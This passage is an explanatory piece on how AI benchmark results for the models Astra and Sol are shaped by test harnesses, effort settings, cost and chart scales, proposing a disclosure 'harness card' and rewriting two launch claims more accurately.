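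To judge risk, testers need the best result anyone could plausibly get from a model, so they should remove limits an attacker wouldn't face. OpenAI did some of this when it tested Astra without the customer version's safeguards and dropped a six-hour time limit on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

A limit made a large difference on another test, which used 20 recent flaws in the V8 engine of Google's Chrome browser. Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns, but 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times the first figure and just over three times the second. TNW reports that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that Sol doesn't offer commercially. That is a reason to leave that score out of a product comparison, but not out of a risk assessment, because someone with direct access to the model could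 use that level.

Claims about intelligence need more evidence, because they require showing that memory, effort and tools are all unlikely to explain the gain. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Astra outscored Sol on ARC-AGI-3 when both used the same harness, so different memory features can't explain its lead, and the tester gave neither model tools. Extra effort also seems unlikely to explain the lead, since Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", though it may have reasoned in its visible replies.

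Better note-taking and practice on similar games remain possible explanations for Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says its harness settings don't specifically target the benchmark, but that statement doesn't cover the training data. The result may not set Astra apart from other models, because TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

The evidence from other tests is mixed. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many benchmarks, and OpenAI's own table lists scores of 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who saw only that index would think Astra was barely an improvement on Sol.

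### A card for every harness

Zhang and colleagues propose that testers publish a seven-part "harness card" with each agent score. The examples below come from the most elaborate harness in their experiment.

| Part | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Computing environment, internet access, limits on time and steps | Isolated container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | List of tools, their format, error messages, any hidden software | Task-relevant tools with short descriptions |
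| Context | Context limit, compaction, search, lasting memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, search that returns five earlier steps |
| Scheduling | Rules for stopping, retrying and going back | Three attempts, return to any of the last three saved states |
| Observability | Logs, and whether anyone can audit failures | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on the model's work | Self-checks, output validation, detection of unusual behaviour |
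| Governance | Permissions and points where a person must approve | List of approved tools |

Comparing two cards shows where their harnesses differ, but measuring how much each difference matters requires an experiment. Zhang and colleagues recommend running at least two models with each of two harnesses. The final runs of their own larger experiment cost about $216. ARC Prize's 12 official runs of Astra cost about $359,000 in total, so repeating them would be much harder to fund.

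The card has no field for reasoning effort, or for how many runs and settings the tester tried before choosing a result to publish. A company could fill in every field honestly and still compare its own model, run in a carefully chosen harness, with a rival's model run in a plain one. Zhang and colleagues accept that disclosure alone may not prevent this.

Outsiders can't always complete the card, because they can't see everything that a company's service does before it returns an answer.

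Scores can also change after publication. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered figures. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a figure. OpenAI (2026) does this in Astra's system card, its technical report on the model. A dated entry there explains that OpenAI corrected some health scores because a test had been misconfigured.

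### Showing the score and the cost

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and connects the points for the same model at different effort levels. With the harness labelled as well, readers can see whether a higher score took more money or different software.

The cost of a run depends partly on how well the model does, so it isn't the same as a budget. With the Standard harness, Astra cost nearly twice as much with effort set to "none" as at maximum effort, perhaps because a model that plays badly takes more turns. To show what a system can do for $20,000, a tester would have to stop every run at that amount. According to its notes, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every official Astra run cost more, so a chart that followed this rule would leave out the best results.

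Comparing an AI's costs with a person's is even harder. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. It also estimated that the energy a tester's brain used would cost about 0.067 cents per game as electricity. Astra therefore cost about 19 times as much as a person who finished the game if the chart uses testers' pay, or about half a million times as much if it uses the electricity estimate.

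### Charts without a natural unit

A higher test score is usually good evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. Going from 10% to 20% might take a much larger or smaller improvement in ability than going from 80% to 90%, whereas a rise in temperature from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as a rise from 20 to 30. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every current measure of AI capability has this problem.

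ARC-AGI-3 scores can exaggerate differences in efficiency because the formula squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions. Suppose that Sol and Astra both finished every level, and that each used its own fixed multiple of the human number of actions throughout. Their scores of 7.8% and 62.7% would mean that Sol needed about 3.6 times as many actions as a typical person and Astra about 1.26 times as many. Astra's score would be eight times Sol's, but Astra would be less than three times as efficient. Neither ratio measures how much more intelligent Astra is.

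The choice of scale can also make the same progress look steady or explosive. The essay calculates that a model's time horizon roughly doubles with every 6 points it gains on METR's tasks, so fairly steady gains in score become increasingly large gains in hours. The essay gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If hours were units of capability, the step between those two versions would, oddly, count as a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

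The Epoch Capabilities Index looks steadier, but its units depend on an assumed formula. Under this formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Other formulas can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently, though according to the essay the broad picture would hardly change.

Both charts show faster progress from 2024, but the essay suggests that a shared fault may explain why they agree. Newer tests concentrate on reasoning and show larger differences between recent models, which could make steady progress seem to speed up on both charts. In the index's data, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as sensitive to differences in capability as earlier ones. The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive, and the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time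 may have caused a real acceleration.

Charts can still be useful despite these problems. Hours of human work are a sensible unit for someone estimating labour costs, and testing whether a system can do a particular job doesn't require a scale. But anyone charting Sol and Astra should label the axis "score on ARC-AGI-3" instead of "intelligence", use a different symbol for each harness, and draw lines only between results from the same harness. Anyone who claims that a model is "twice as good" should specify what doubled, such as task length.

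### Two claims rewritten

TNW's launch report gave Astra's 99.9% on a benchmark "where its predecessor scored just 7.8%". A fairer version would put the matched comparison first:

> GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, up from 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model with the same test software. Astra scored 99.9% when the software also kept the model's private reasoning between moves and summarised long histories. At launch, OpenAI had no score for the older model with these additions. The games don't show how well Astra handles open-ended work.

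ASCII.jp's headline, *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, says that Astra's "power to take on the unknown" surpasses that of humans. The article explains the two harnesses further down, but the headline presents a result about moves in a game as a claim about people in general.

The people in ARC Prize's comparison came from about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline leaves out anyone who failed a level, which makes it harder to beat than the average person would be. But the comparison counts only moves, and Astra can do a great deal of computing before each one. The 96% figure also comes from the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. A more accurate version would be:

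> GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than a typical successful player on 96% of levels in a set of puzzle games, using software that preserved its reasoning between moves. The result doesn't show whether it would beat practised players, or how it compares with people on unfamiliar tasks outside such games.
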